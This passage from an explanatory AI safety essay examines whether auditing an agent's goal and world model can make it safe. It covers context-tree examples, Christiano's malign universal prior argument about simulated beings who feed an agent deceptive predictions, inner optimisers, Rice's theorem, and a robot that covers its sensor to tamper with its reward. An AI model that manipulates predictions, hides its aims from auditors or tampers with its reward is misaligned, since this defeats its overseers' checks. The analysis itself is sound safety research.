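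One commenter on Byrnes's post hoped to find an AIXI-like structure inside a trained network and replace the part that holds its values. Someone who works on AIXI replied that part of this plan is very hard because AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which they called "an insultingly rich belief representation language". A program that predicts the lake correctly might not contain a variable for fish. AIXI avoids ontological crises only because its goal is the reward signal, which stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world.

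### Two models with the same record

Even a correct goal leads to different actions under different beliefs, and evidence does not always distinguish between those beliefs. A class of two context trees is enough to show this.

An agent runs a machine with a warning lamp. Each button press either makes a part, which earns 10 points, or jams the machine, which loses 100. The agent has pressed the button 99 times, always with the lamp off, and the machine has never jammed. One tree ignores the lamp, while the other keeps separate counts for lamp on and lamp off. Both use the KT rule from the earlier examples.

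| | Tree that ignores the lamp | Tree that branches on the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jam with the lamp off | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a jam with the lamp on | 0.5% | 50% |
| Expected points from pressing with the lamp on | +9.45 | −45 |

The two trees gave the same probability to every result so far, so the posterior still equals the prior, one half for each tree. A million more presses with the lamp off would not change that.

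When the lamp comes on for the first time, pressing is worth about −17.8 points with equal weights, so the agent waits. If the designer had given the first tree a prior of 90%, pressing would be worth +4.0 and the agent would press. Its goal, planner and evidence are the same in both cases. The auditor also can't assume that the cautious tree is the safe one, because waiting is dangerous if the lamp means that the boiler will burst unless someone presses the button.

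The gap is at least visible in the trees, because the count for "lamp on" is zero. The true model may also be missing from the class, as in the empty maze, but this problem arises even when the class contains it.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

When hypotheses can be arbitrary programs, one of them may match the past perfectly and make a confident prediction about the lamp that no data supports. Most such programs have too little weight to matter. If adding an arbitrary exception to a good program takes 30 extra bits, the result has about a billionth of the original's weight. A short program that goes wrong at an important moment would be more worrying.

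Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described how this could happen in a 2016 essay about the universal prior, the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses. A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in it. The program also needs a rule for which part of that universe to output as its prediction. The inhabitants might work out that agents elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, and arrange matter where a simple rule would read it. They would predict an agent's observations correctly to keep their program's weight high, then give a false prediction when it served their aims.

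The correct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and outputs what the agent's camera sees. It has to specify where in the universe that camera is, which could take many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can work out which camera to predict themselves, by concentrating on the observations that matter most for decisions. If their program is 20 bits shorter as a result, its prior weight is about a million times that of the correct one. An auditor who could read only the design and the goal would find nothing wrong with either, and the inhabitants' program would have predicted correctly every time so far.

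The argument is speculative and disputed. AIXI is uncomputable, so a real agent would need an approximation that gives each hypothesis limited computing time. The inhabitants would then have to understand the agent's prior well enough to manipulate it, while using less computation than the agent needs to run it. In the debate over *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, sceptics find it unclear whether such a gap in computation exists. One reply is that such gaps are extremely common, because nearly every problem has algorithms of very different efficiency. For example, a naive method of sorting a million names takes on the order of a trillion steps, while a good one takes about 20 million.

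An approximate prior may also contain simulated beings who use an even rougher approximation, and so on. To predict what the outermost agent will do, we need to know whether this series converges or small errors grow at each level. This is a reason to doubt confident conclusions on either side.

A hypothesis can also cause trouble without hidden beings. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined an agent whose readable goal is to make paperclips, but which comes to believe that everything it sees is a simulation and that the simulators will make real paperclips if it takes a particular action. That belief could justify almost any action. Someone pointed out in reply that this isn't a problem if one is confident that the world model is true, and doubted that the models inside language models would take this form. But partial transparency was supposed to work without checking the world model.

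Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms that become intelligent will also develop internal optimisers, whose targets may differ from the one in the code. He notes in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that a short algorithm does not necessarily make it easier to determine what the system is optimising. Training a transformer to predict text also has a one-line objective, but knowing it doesn't tell us what the trained network pursues, as with the CoinRun agent. Wyeth concludes that safety has to be a property of the design, though he still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help designers choose the target wisely.

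A hypothesis can contain an optimiser and still be harmless. For example, a program that predicts KataGo's moves well must contain something that plays Go well, but it does no harm if the agent uses its output only to forecast KataGo's moves. An auditor would need to distinguish this program from one that shapes its forecasts to influence the agent.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior, as opposed to its code, has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published this result, known as Rice's theorem, in 1953.

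The proof shows that any such test would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden message. Given any program $q$, we write a new program that runs $q$ silently and then prints the message. The new program prints the message exactly when $q$ halts, so the checker could determine whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

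The theorem still allows a checker to succeed on many programs if it can return "don't know" for the rest, or to succeed on every program in a restricted class. A trained network that performs a fixed number of operations per step and runs for a limited time is in such a class. For example, the bandit network has about a trillion possible histories of 20 pulls, and a computer could check them all in under two weeks at a million per second. In this respect, a small trained network is easier to verify than AIXI, whose hypotheses include every program.

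The theorem does not apply to context tree weighting either. A tree gives its forecast after at most $D$ steps, so it always halts, and it contains only branches and counts, so it cannot contain a simulated universe. It cannot give a confident forecast for a pattern that has not appeared in its data, because an empty leaf always gives a probability of one half.

The restriction also lets an auditor check some claims about every possible history. With the counts held fixed, a history either follows a path already stored in the context tree or leaves it at a node with no further data. The tree therefore has at most one forecast for the next bit per stored node, and a program can list them all in one pass. In the tiger task, the auditor could use the tree for the leading reward digit to find every situation in which the agent gives less than a 1% chance of meeting the tiger after opening a door.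 At a microsecond per node, checking the 230 million nodes estimated for Pacman would take less than four minutes. Claims about several bits or several steps are harder to check because the number of combinations multiplies.

The drawback, as Pacman showed, is that no bounded tree can remember which corridors are empty. World models written in Python, like WorldCoder's, are far more expressive, but Rice's theorem applies to Python programs in general. A designer could guarantee that every model halts by allowing only loops with a fixed limit, but proving that a model never makes a particular prediction could still take an impractical amount of computing.

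Restricting the hypotheses also doesn't correct the goal. If the cleaning robot used context trees and covered its sensor while exploring at random, the trees would record the rewards that followed, and the planner could then choose to cover the sensor again.
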